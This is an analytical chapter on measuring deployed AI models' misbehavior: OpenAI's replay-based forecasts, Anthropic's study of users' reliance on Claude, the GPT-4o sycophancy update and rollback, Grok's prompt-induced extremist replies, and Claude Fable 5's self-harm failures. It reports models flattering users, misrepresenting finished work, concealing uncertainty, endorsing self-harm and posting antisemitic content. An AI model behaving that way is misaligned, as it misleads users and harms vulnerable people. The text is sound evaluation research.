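By July 2026 OpenAI was using replays in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, based on ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. It compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol on those conversations with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same conversations. In the notation above, this is $r(5.6 \to 5.5)\,/\,r(5.5 \to 5.5)$, the first of the three ratios.

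The GPT-5.4 forecasts show why. If the replay setup halves every harassment rate, comparing a simulated new rate with a real old one shows an improvement that never happened. Comparing two simulated rates cancels the halving, but only if the setup distorts both models' rates equally, which is not guaranteed. In the earlier study, under the same assumption as before, the real harassment rate was 1.2 times the replayed rate for GPT-5, 2.1 times for GPT-5.1 and 1.5 times for GPT-5.2.

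OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 on average. Changes in two categories passed its statistical test. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses to users with mental health problems fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the deceptive behaviors, concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresenting finished work by about 30%. The test has a 10% chance of flagging a change when there is none, and OpenAI did not correct for running it on many categories. With 20 categories, as in the earlier study, one or two significant changes could easily appear by chance.

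The simulation also contained no calculator hacking. In March, this would have been weak evidence that the behavior would be absent from real traffic, because the replay for GPT-5.4 had missed about 95% of it. It is stronger evidence now if the repairs to the replay software worked. In a check reported in the card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median gap was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for deceptive behavior.

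To judge whether such gaps are just noise, the card uses a formula based on the number of flagged replies. Let $k_{\text{prod}}$ be the count in real traffic and $k_{\text{sim}}$ the count in the replay. If the true rates are equal, the ratio of the two measured rates should fall within this factor of 1, in either direction, about 90% of the time:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{k}}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k_{\text{prod}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{sim}}}$$

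With 20 flagged replies on each side, k is 10 and the factor is 1.68, so a 1.5-fold gap would be consistent with noise. With 200 on each side, the factor falls to 1.18, and the same gap would point to a real fault in the replay. By this standard, most of the gaps in forbidden content were consistent with noise, but several of the gaps in deceptive behavior were not.

All of this tests the simulation of a model already in use. It does not test a forecast, because the prefixes come from the deployment under study and already show what users did. The natural way to test forecasting would have been to compare the forecasts in GPT-5.5's system card with the model's later behavior. OpenAI reports that it could not do this fairly because it had since changed the simulation pipeline so much that the new production rates and the old forecasts were no longer comparable. It says it will prioritize such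 checks for future cards.

The same problem arises when reading the published rates as one series. The card forecasts a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 turns, while GPT-5.4's actual rate in the earlier study was 63.4, which would be a sevenfold improvement. But the rate of bad mental health responses is about 30 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, against 5.2 for GPT-5.4, which would be a sixfold deterioration. Such large changes in opposite directions look more like a change in measurement than a change in the models, and the card gives no way to convert one scale into the other. A company that improves its measurement method between releases needs to run the old and new versions side by side on at least one model, or it can't tell whether its earlier forecasts were accurate.

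The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) do not report how the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT turned out. The GPT-5.6 card gave its ChatGPT forecasts in the corresponding chapters, but the only replay in the GPT-6 Astra chapters is of employees' coding-agent work.

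## Claude users' growing reliance on its judgment, 2024 to 2025: a trend with several possible causes

OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations because it had kept them, but Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To study whether people had come to rely more on Claude's judgment, its researchers had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that such reliance became more common in rated conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, but could not determine why.

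### What the study counts

The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did after the chat. The study therefore measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

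It takes three forms. Reality distortion potential means the AI may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that a neighbor is spying on them through their television. Value judgment distortion potential means the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential means the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it.

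Sharma and colleagues rated each form of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves: the user treats the AI as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

These rates reflect the behavior of both the user and Claude. Reality distortion potential depends mostly on Claude's replies. The other two forms depend heavily on what the user asks for and accepts, although Claude can respond to a request for a verdict by asking what matters to the user.

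The study also differs from OpenAI's measurements by counting conversations instead of replies. A conversation can be rated moderate because of small distortions repeated over many messages, so the rate could rise if conversations became longer, even if Claude's average reply stayed the same.

### The classifiers and how well they work

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which AI models read conversations and people see only aggregated results. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for disempowerment potential. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as the user regretting a message they had sent.

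To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. Agreement within one level doesn't rule out errors in the study's main results, which count conversations rated moderate or severe. A classifier that rates mild cases as moderate is only one level off, but it inflates that count.

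In a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first filter threw out about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three forms. If it missed the same proportion every month, the rates would be too low but the trend would be roughly right. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem because they could distort the trend. For example, if newer Claude models write more warmly and Opus 4.5 tends to mistake warmth for agreement, the measured rate would rise even if Claude endorsed no more false beliefs than before. The published validation does not give separate accuracy figures for older and newer conversations.

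The tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, has a related weakness, which Anthropic (2026) describes in an account of opening it to outside researchers. If a question is poorly worded, the tool can sort conversations into misleading categories, and the errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

### One week in December 2025

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. The classifiers also found signs of actual disempowerment, with reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably undercounts, since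 someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

The rates differ greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, according to the paper's text, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. Society and culture had a rate of roughly 5%, as did healthcare and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations.

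With differences this large, the traffic mix has a strong effect on the total. If ten percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least

$$0.10 \times (8\% - 1\%) = 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

with no change in the model. To see how large that is, compare it with the overall rate in December. The study's detailed analyses cover 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, 7,883 with value judgment distortion potential and 13,172 with action distortion potential. If no conversation belongs to more than one group, the overall rate was about 1.9%. If the groups overlap as much as possible, it was about 0.9%. An extra 0.7 points would therefore increase the rate by more than a third.

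A ten-point shift would be very large, though, because it would more than double the share of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which was below about 8%. A one-point shift would add 0.07 points, or between 4% and 8% of the total.

The topic shares also can't serve directly as weights in the formula for the crude rate. They add up to well over 100% because one conversation can have several labels. Software accounts for about 40%, education and career for 38%, and business and finance for 26%. A standardized rate would require a single main topic for each conversation.

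Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Even within personal advice, then, a change in what people ask about could noticeably change the overall sycophancy rate.

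### The rise in rated conversations

Because a single week of data can't show a trend, Sharma and colleagues used conversations in which someone had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They classified 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,857 from each month except the last, which was incomplete and had 6,475. The same models rated all of them with the same instructions, so a change of grader can't explain the trend.

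All three forms became more common. The researchers show the rise mainly in charts and quote few of the values. By November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations had mild reality distortion potential and about 4% showed moderate vulnerability. Signs of actual reality distortion began to climb in June 2025, reached about 1% by August and then fell partway back. Chance is a poor explanation for such changes, since the standard error of a 4% rate in a full month's sample is only about 0.1 percentage points.

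These levels don't describe Claude's ordinary traffic. The August figure of 1% for actual reality distortion in the rated conversations is about twenty times the rate in the random sample from December. The researchers warn against comparing the two sources directly, but they consider the trend within the rated conversations informative.

The rise was steepest after May 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in late May, so the new models may have contributed. But the increase continued over several months instead of happening all at once, which led Sharma and colleagues to conclude that the release alone cannot explain it. The gradual increase supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because users may take months to discover what a new model can do for them, and some keep using an older one (see "Who ends up using which model: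 user choice, routing and changed prompting").

### Stratifying by topic

A change in topics, rather than a change in the model, could explain the rise. To test this, the researchers sorted the rated conversations into 20 domains and looked closely at the six with the most disempowerment potential, which include mental health and personal relationships. All six made up a growing share of rated conversations while software's share fell, so the changing mix of topics contributed to the rise.

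But the rates also rose within the six domains, so a changing mix of topics can't be the whole explanation. If people had only switched from asking about code to asking about their relationships, the rate among relationship conversations would have stayed flat.

There are signs that the rate of disempowerment potential rose in software conversations too. In an appendix to the study, the correlation between software's monthly share of conversations and its rate of disempowerment potential is −0.92. Software's share was falling over the period, so this implies that its rate was mostly rising. The cause is therefore unlikely to be specific to emotional subjects, although this inference is weaker because the labels overlap. A conversation about both a programming job and burnout might count under both software and mental health.

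For mental health, the correlation is +0.92. Sharma and colleagues note that this is consistent with users preferring conversations with more disempowerment potential, but that other explanations are possible. The correlation is very weak evidence of such a preference, because two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated.

The study charts each domain's monthly share and rate. It does not use Kitagawa's formula to divide the total rise between changes in share and changes in rate, which would require a single domain label per conversation.

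### Change within a stratum

Even an exact split would not settle the model's role, because the users and requests within a domain can change. The "relationships" domain, for example, includes both people who want help with a birthday message and people deciding whether to leave a violent partner.

Suppose that 90% of relationship conversations are routine, with a 4% rate of disempowerment potential, and 10% involve a crisis, with a rate of 44%. The rate for the whole domain is

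$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 44\% = 8\%$$

If the share of crisis conversations doubles to 20%, the domain's rate rises by half, to 12%, even though Claude treats each kind of conversation as before. Kitagawa's formula, applied to domains, would count the entire increase as a rate effect.

Users' vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor, so it might explain much of the trend. Stratifying by vulnerability as well as by topic would adjust for that rise, but it could also hide some of the model's effect. The classifier can detect only the vulnerability that users reveal, and a warmer model may lead them to reveal more. Measured vulnerability would then be partly a consequence of the model, like blood pressure in Pearl's example.

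### More distress, more disclosure or a different model

Sharma and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in vulnerability. Users may really have been in more distress, though they consider this unlikely because there is no reason to expect a clear trend across the population. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. Or the people who rate conversations may have changed.

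More disclosure would easily explain the vulnerability ratings, since a user who has asked about their marriage for months might start to mention their panic attacks. It would explain the increase in reality distortion potential less directly, because that rating depends on what Claude tells the user. Disclosure could still contribute if people brought Claude more suspicions and one-sided stories that it might wrongly confirm.

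The researchers also suggest that familiarity with Claude may make people more comfortable seeking advice. This would increase reliance among existing users, whereas a change in the user base would bring in people who relied on Claude from the start. The two effects would look the same in a chart of monthly totals.

Claude's own behavior may also have changed. Evidence from Anthropic's other tests is mixed and doesn't cover the most important months. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. In these tests, one AI model played the user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the result. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were in use by the end of October 2025, which might help explain why actual reality distortion fell back late in the period.

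The tests don't compare Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 with the models they replaced, so they can't show whether the May releases contributed to the June rise. The tests measure flattery and false agreement, but action distortion potential often arises when Claude competently writes the message a user asked for.

Training on user ratings is one way a model could become worse. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to rated conversations in general. If Anthropic trained Claude to earn such ratings, the training might accidentally encourage responses that could disempower users.

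Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They generated 32 replies from Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This is some evidence against a strong effect of training, but the prompts were artificial and the researchers describe their grader as noisy.

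### Selection through the feedback button

Rated conversations pose a further problem, since the chance that someone clicks a button may depend on the conversation. Let $p$ be the true share of conversations with disempowerment potential and $q$ their share among rated conversations. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a user rates a conversation with such potential, and $f_0$ the chance that a user rates any other conversation. Then

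$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{f_1}{f_0}$$

If $f_1/f_0$ stays constant, the rated conversations overstate or understate the level but still show the direction of the trend. If the ratio changes, they can show a trend that doesn't exist.

In an invented example, Claude has a million conversations a month, and 1% of them have disempowerment potential. Users consistently rate 2% of that group. They rate 1% of the other conversations at first, but later only 0.5%.

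| | All conversations | Rated at first | Rated later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disempowerment potential | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Others | 990,000 | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Share with potential | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The measured rate nearly doubles while the true rate stays at 1%. Half of the ordinary ratings have disappeared, but an analyst who samples the same number of rated conversations from each month, as Sharma and colleagues did, would not see that drop.

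The researchers suggest that people may rate fewer ordinary conversations because, as models improve, fewer users click thumbs-down to complain about basic failures. Conversations about personal troubles would then make up more of the rated sample. The researchers' monthly figures allow a partial check. The thumbs-up share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 81.7% in April 2025, which fits a decline in complaints. But it barely moved from May (81.5%) to October (83.7%), the period when disempowerment potential rose fastest.

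The falling share of complaints would have its greatest possible effect if the rate of disempowerment potential stayed constant among thumbs-up conversations and was zero among thumbs-down ones. The rate among all rated conversations would then grow in proportion to the thumbs-up share, rising 15% between December and October but less than 3% between May and October. A smaller share of complaints therefore can't account for the sharp rise around June.

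Other kinds of selection remain possible. Satisfied programmers might have stopped clicking thumbs-up, perhaps because they had moved to a separate coding tool, while people in long emotional conversations kept clicking it. The thumbs-up share could have stayed the same even so. But losing programmers would not by itself raise the rate among mental health conversations, so selection would also have to occur within domains. For example, people with a quick question about their medication might have stopped rating answers while people in distress continued.

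The study's filtering rates suggest how strong selection is. The first filter, meant to catch conversations that might involve reliance, passed about 22% of a test sample of rated conversations, about three times the 7% it passed in random traffic from December. The two samples may come from different months, and the comparison does not show whether selection became stronger during 2025.

### Data that could separate the explanations

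Anthropic could avoid the problem of selective ratings by classifying a random sample of all conversations each month before deleting them. It would need to keep only the counts. The December 2025 sample could be the first in this series, and outsiders could in principle add to it. Anthropic has since let three outside research groups use its privacy-preserving tool on about 250,000 conversations each, from April and May 2026.

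The study looked at each conversation in isolation, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether new users caused the rise. If people who joined in 2024 relied on Claude no more in late 2025 than when they started, new users probably caused the increase. If their reliance rose as fast as everyone else's, new users are an unlikely cause, but growing familiarity with Claude or changes in the model could still explain it. Comparing new and long-time users of the same model in the same month would help separate those two explanations, if the groups were otherwise similar.

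Researchers could test the model more directly by giving conversations from 2024 to the models of 2025, and the reverse. Anthropic's post on wellbeing describes a similar test, in which newer models continued older conversations shared through the feedback button. In conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In conversations that might contain sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%.

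These figures measure how well a model recovers from an earlier model's replies, as Anthropic points out for the self-harm test. To explain the trend, a replay would also need to start from users' opening messages and continue for many turns with a simulated user, because most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential got worse as they went on, with the user building on each confirmation.

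The strongest test of a model's effect would be a randomized trial, one of the methods Sharma and colleagues recommend for future work. At the next release, Anthropic could give the new model to a random half of its users for a few months and leave the others with the old one. Changes in the public's habits would affect both halves equally, so any difference in disempowerment potential between them, measured in all conversations and not only rated ones, would be due to the model. That difference would include the effect of people confiding more in the new model, but not the effect of any new users it attracted to Claude, because they would not have been in the trial.

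## Model weights or system prompt: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5

A randomized trial of a new model measures the combined effect of everything that changed with it, usually including the system prompt. A developer fixing a fault needs to know whether the weights or the prompt caused it. Rewriting a prompt is much faster than training new weights, but a better prompt in the company's own app doesn't help customers who use the same weights through the API.

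### How a prompt changes a fixed model

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text it has received so far. That text starts with the system prompt and continues with the conversation. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt and $x$ for the conversation, the probability of a reply $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$$

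Editing $s$ changes this probability while $\theta$ stays the same, as rewording a question would. But the system prompt is part of every conversation on its product surface, whereas a user's wording affects only one. If an edit raises the chance of an incident from 1 in 100,000 replies to 3 in 100,000, the app's misbehavior rate triples as soon as the edit takes effect. An edit can increase misbehavior without mentioning it. For instance, OpenAI has found that prompts urging an agent to persist make its behavior worse (see "More agents, more incidents: public reports and OpenAI's internal coding traffic").

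A rate labeled only with a model's name can therefore be an average over several configurations. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how he tracks the changes. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 with one prompt in October 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 without changing the version number. It updated the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice. It does not publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and developers who use the API write their own. Willison concludes that important parts of the app prompts are also unpublished. He relies on Claude Fable 5.1's description of rules for ending a conversation that do not appear in the published text, but a model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence.

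One name can also cover several sets of weights. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each involving new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### GPT-4o: an update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

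OpenAI traces the change to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's replies and high-scoring replies are made more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each of these had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

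Before the launch, OpenAI had run A/B tests, which are randomized trials of the kind that could have settled the question about Claude in 2025. The users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it.

OpenAI's A/B tests compared models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. But the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, and people sometimes give good ratings to replies that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model could do better on the tests. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded positively.

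By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It first edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI confirmed that an instruction to match the user's "vibe" in GPT-4o's old system prompt had not caused the model's sycophancy, although the prompt had briefly looked like the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025) then published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt contained the "vibe" instruction, and the new one told the model to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison later added OpenAI's confirmation, and other people reported that the "vibe" line had been in the prompt for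 much longer.

The line was already in the prompt before the flattery began in late April, so it cannot by itself explain the change, though the new weights might have responded to it more strongly than the old ones did. The new prompt's success also does not show that the old prompt was at fault, because an instruction to avoid flattery can reduce flattery whatever its cause.

### The rollback as evidence

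A rollback restores an earlier version and changes little else. If the misbehavior starts when a company releases new weights and stops when it restores the old ones, a change in users is an unlikely explanation. For users to explain GPT-4o's flattery, hundreds of millions of people would have had to start asking for it around April 25 and stop a few days later. Doctors use the same reasoning when they stop a drug to see whether a suspected side effect goes away.

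OpenAI also edited the system prompt the night before it began rolling back the weights, so comparing Sunday's replies with Wednesday's would mix the effects of the two fixes. OpenAI has not specified which prompt accompanied the restored weights. A comparison with the days before April 24 is cleaner if OpenAI also went back to the old prompt.

Over the weekend, people were also posting screenshots of the model's most absurd praise, and some had probably written prompts designed to get it. Even without a rollback, the number of sycophantic replies would have risen with the publicity and fallen as people lost interest.

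It is also unclear when the problem began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on April 27 that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). If he was right, withdrawing just the latest update would have removed only part of the problem.

OpenAI could have separated the rollback from the publicity because it did not restore the old version for everyone at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman announced on April 29 that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. Suppose that graders had flagged 900 sycophantic replies per 100,000 among free users before the switch and 300 after it, while the rate among paying users, who were still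 waiting, fell from 700 to 650 over the same hours. The paying users' decline of 50 estimates the effect of everything except the rollback. The rollback's own effect is then

$$(300 - 900) - (650 - 700) = -550$$

This calculation assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Those numbers are invented because OpenAI published no sycophancy rate for any stage of the episode. The evidence that the rollback worked is OpenAI's own judgment that the restored version was more balanced.

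The rollback removed the new reward signal, the memory changes and the fresher data together, so even perfect measurements of its effect could show only that the update as a whole was responsible. OpenAI's explanation of which change mattered therefore remains an "early assessment", as the company called it. To test the explanation, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one of the changes.

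### Grok in May 2025: answers to questions nobody had asked

The weights of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently stayed the same while its instructions changed. People on the social network X can call on Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. One user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the South African claims, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that the same thing happened to a baseball podcast that had asked about another player's statistics.

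The replies stopped within a few hours. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub from then on.

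The content of the replies supports xAI's explanation. Users had been asking about baseball, so a change in what users asked cannot account for answers about South Africa. New weights could in principle have had this effect, but a training fault would be unlikely to appear so suddenly, affect a single topic and disappear the same day. There was also a precedent in February, when X users found that someone had added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025).

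Nobody outside xAI can calculate a rate for the May incident. Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the replies, so a researcher who collected Grok's posts a week later would have found fewer of them than users had seen.

### Grok in July 2025: sixteen hours of added instructions

In a worse incident in July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's July 12 explanation, reproduced on the site *Groks instructies*, an update to code upstream of the bot began appending outdated instructions to the model's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, a little over 16 hours later. It said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

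xAI ran ablations to find out which of the 11 appended instructions mattered. An ablation removes one part of a system to check whether the behavior changes. The company blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) also quotes. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a thread full of extremist posts amounted to a request for more extremism. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

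The effect of these instructions therefore depended on the mix of posts Grok was answering. They might have done little harm in a thread about cooking. xAI said it switched off the bot because of "increased abusive usage", so the mix also changed during the 16 hours. People had presumably noticed what Grok would write and set out to get more of it. The instructions would then have raised the misbehavior rate first by changing Grok's replies to ordinary posts, and then by attracting users who wanted offensive ones.

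Besides the ablations, xAI offered two pieces of evidence that the weights did not cause the offensive replies. No other service using a Grok model was affected. And after deleting the instructions, the company simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. The simulation is more convincing because it changed the instructions while keeping the conversations fixed, whereas other Grok services have different users from the X bot and don't normally answer threads of strangers' posts. But xAI published no counts from the ablations or the simulations, so outsiders can't check how much of the behavior went away.

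xAI had also edited Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The appended instructions followed within days. Even if removing the appended instructions stopped the offensive replies, the public line may have contributed, because two instructions can together cause behavior that neither causes alone. To find out, xAI would have had to test the appended instructions with and without the public line.

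Musk's explanations varied. He first called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and then blamed a "system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. On July 12, the day of xAI's statement, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

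That contradicts xAI's account less than it seems to. The added instructions can explain why the behavior started on July 7, while the weights explain why an instruction to be blunt and engaging led to praise of Hitler. A different model with the same 11 instructions might only have become ruder. The evidence xAI described shows that the weights alone were not enough to cause the incident, but it doesn't show that they played no part.

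A few days later, Grok used the word "MechaHitler" again, for a different reason. xAI had launched Grok 4, which has no surname and searched the web when users asked for one. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. The company changed the prompt again to stop this. An analyst counting posts that contain "MechaHitler" would have put both incidents in one category, although search results caused the second.

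Members of Congress were unimpressed by the distinction between the model and its instructions. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, they noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification when Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust in May. They saw a pattern that pointed to gaps in xAI's development and review process. That is a fair point about responsibility, since xAI controls the weights, the prompt and the code that joins them. The company's May promise to publish its prompts would probably not have helped, because the July instructions came from old code and not from an edit to the published text.

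### Testing Grok's old prompts

The New York Times ran a test closer to a controlled experiment. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to judge under the May 16 prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt.

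According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July 11, especially on the government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A single average score would have hidden much of this movement, because the two shifts partly cancel out. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

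If the API served the same weights throughout, only the prompt can explain these differences. But the test measured political slant using survey questions rather than threads on X. It shows that xAI's prompt edits could change Grok's answers substantially, but not how often those edits led to hateful posts.

### Claude Fable 5: one model with two failure rates

Users discovered the problems with GPT-4o and Grok, but Anthropic found problems with Claude Fable 5 before release and dealt with many of them through the system prompt. It released the model on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and is open only to approved organizations. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) reports regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the system prompt of its app, claude.ai,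 largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems.

The evidence comes from simulated conversations, as in Anthropic's sycophancy tests. Experts wrote a description of each user for a Claude model to play, and a conversation passed only if the tested model responded appropriately from start to finish. Anthropic ran each generally available model both through the API with no system prompt and as it appears on claude.ai. These are the shares of suicide and self-harm conversations that each handled appropriately, with margins of error in percentage points:

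| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

Fable 5 failed in 42% of the conversations without a system prompt and in 4% on claude.ai. It had the lowest score of the three models in one column and the highest in the other, so which model is safest for a person in distress depends on where that person uses them.

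The margins are wide because the test was small. If they are 95% intervals, Fable 5's scores come from only about 50 conversations in each setting. The 38-point gap is still far larger than chance would produce. The regression is less certain. Without a prompt, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 70%, while Mythos 5 scored 54% and Fable 5 58%, and differences of 12 to 16 points could be due to chance in samples of this size. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experts, who read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than its predecessors.

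They identified several faults. The model more often suggested substitutes that imitate the sensations of self-harm. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, which have not been shown to help. The model also labeled users' distress with diagnoses, such as depression, that the users had not mentioned. In other conversations, it agreed about as often as Mythos Preview did that self-harm was an effective way to cope or that avoiding professional help made sense.

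The prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026) gives detailed instructions on most of these points, ruling out the substitutes, undisclosed diagnoses and any endorsement of avoiding help in future. Anthropic says the updates made the first two faults less frequent and partly reduced the third, but did less to reduce agreement that self-harm works as a coping mechanism. The company is considering changes to training to address this.

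Three months later, Anthropic was still using the prompt for this. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) shows that the prompt for the next version, Fable 5.1, has a new instruction not to tell people that self-harm works or helps. This suggests that training had not fully removed the behavior, although Anthropic may have added the instruction as a precaution.

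None of these instructions reach an API customer automatically. If a company builds a companionship app on Fable 5 and writes a prompt about the app's cheerful personality, a user in crisis gets the weights without Anthropic's repair. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, but their prompts will vary. A failure rate for "Claude Fable 5" therefore depends on the shares of the two kinds of traffic. If a fraction $a$ of such conversations came through the API with no relevant instructions and failed as often as in the test, the overall rate would be

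$$4\% + 38\% \times a$$

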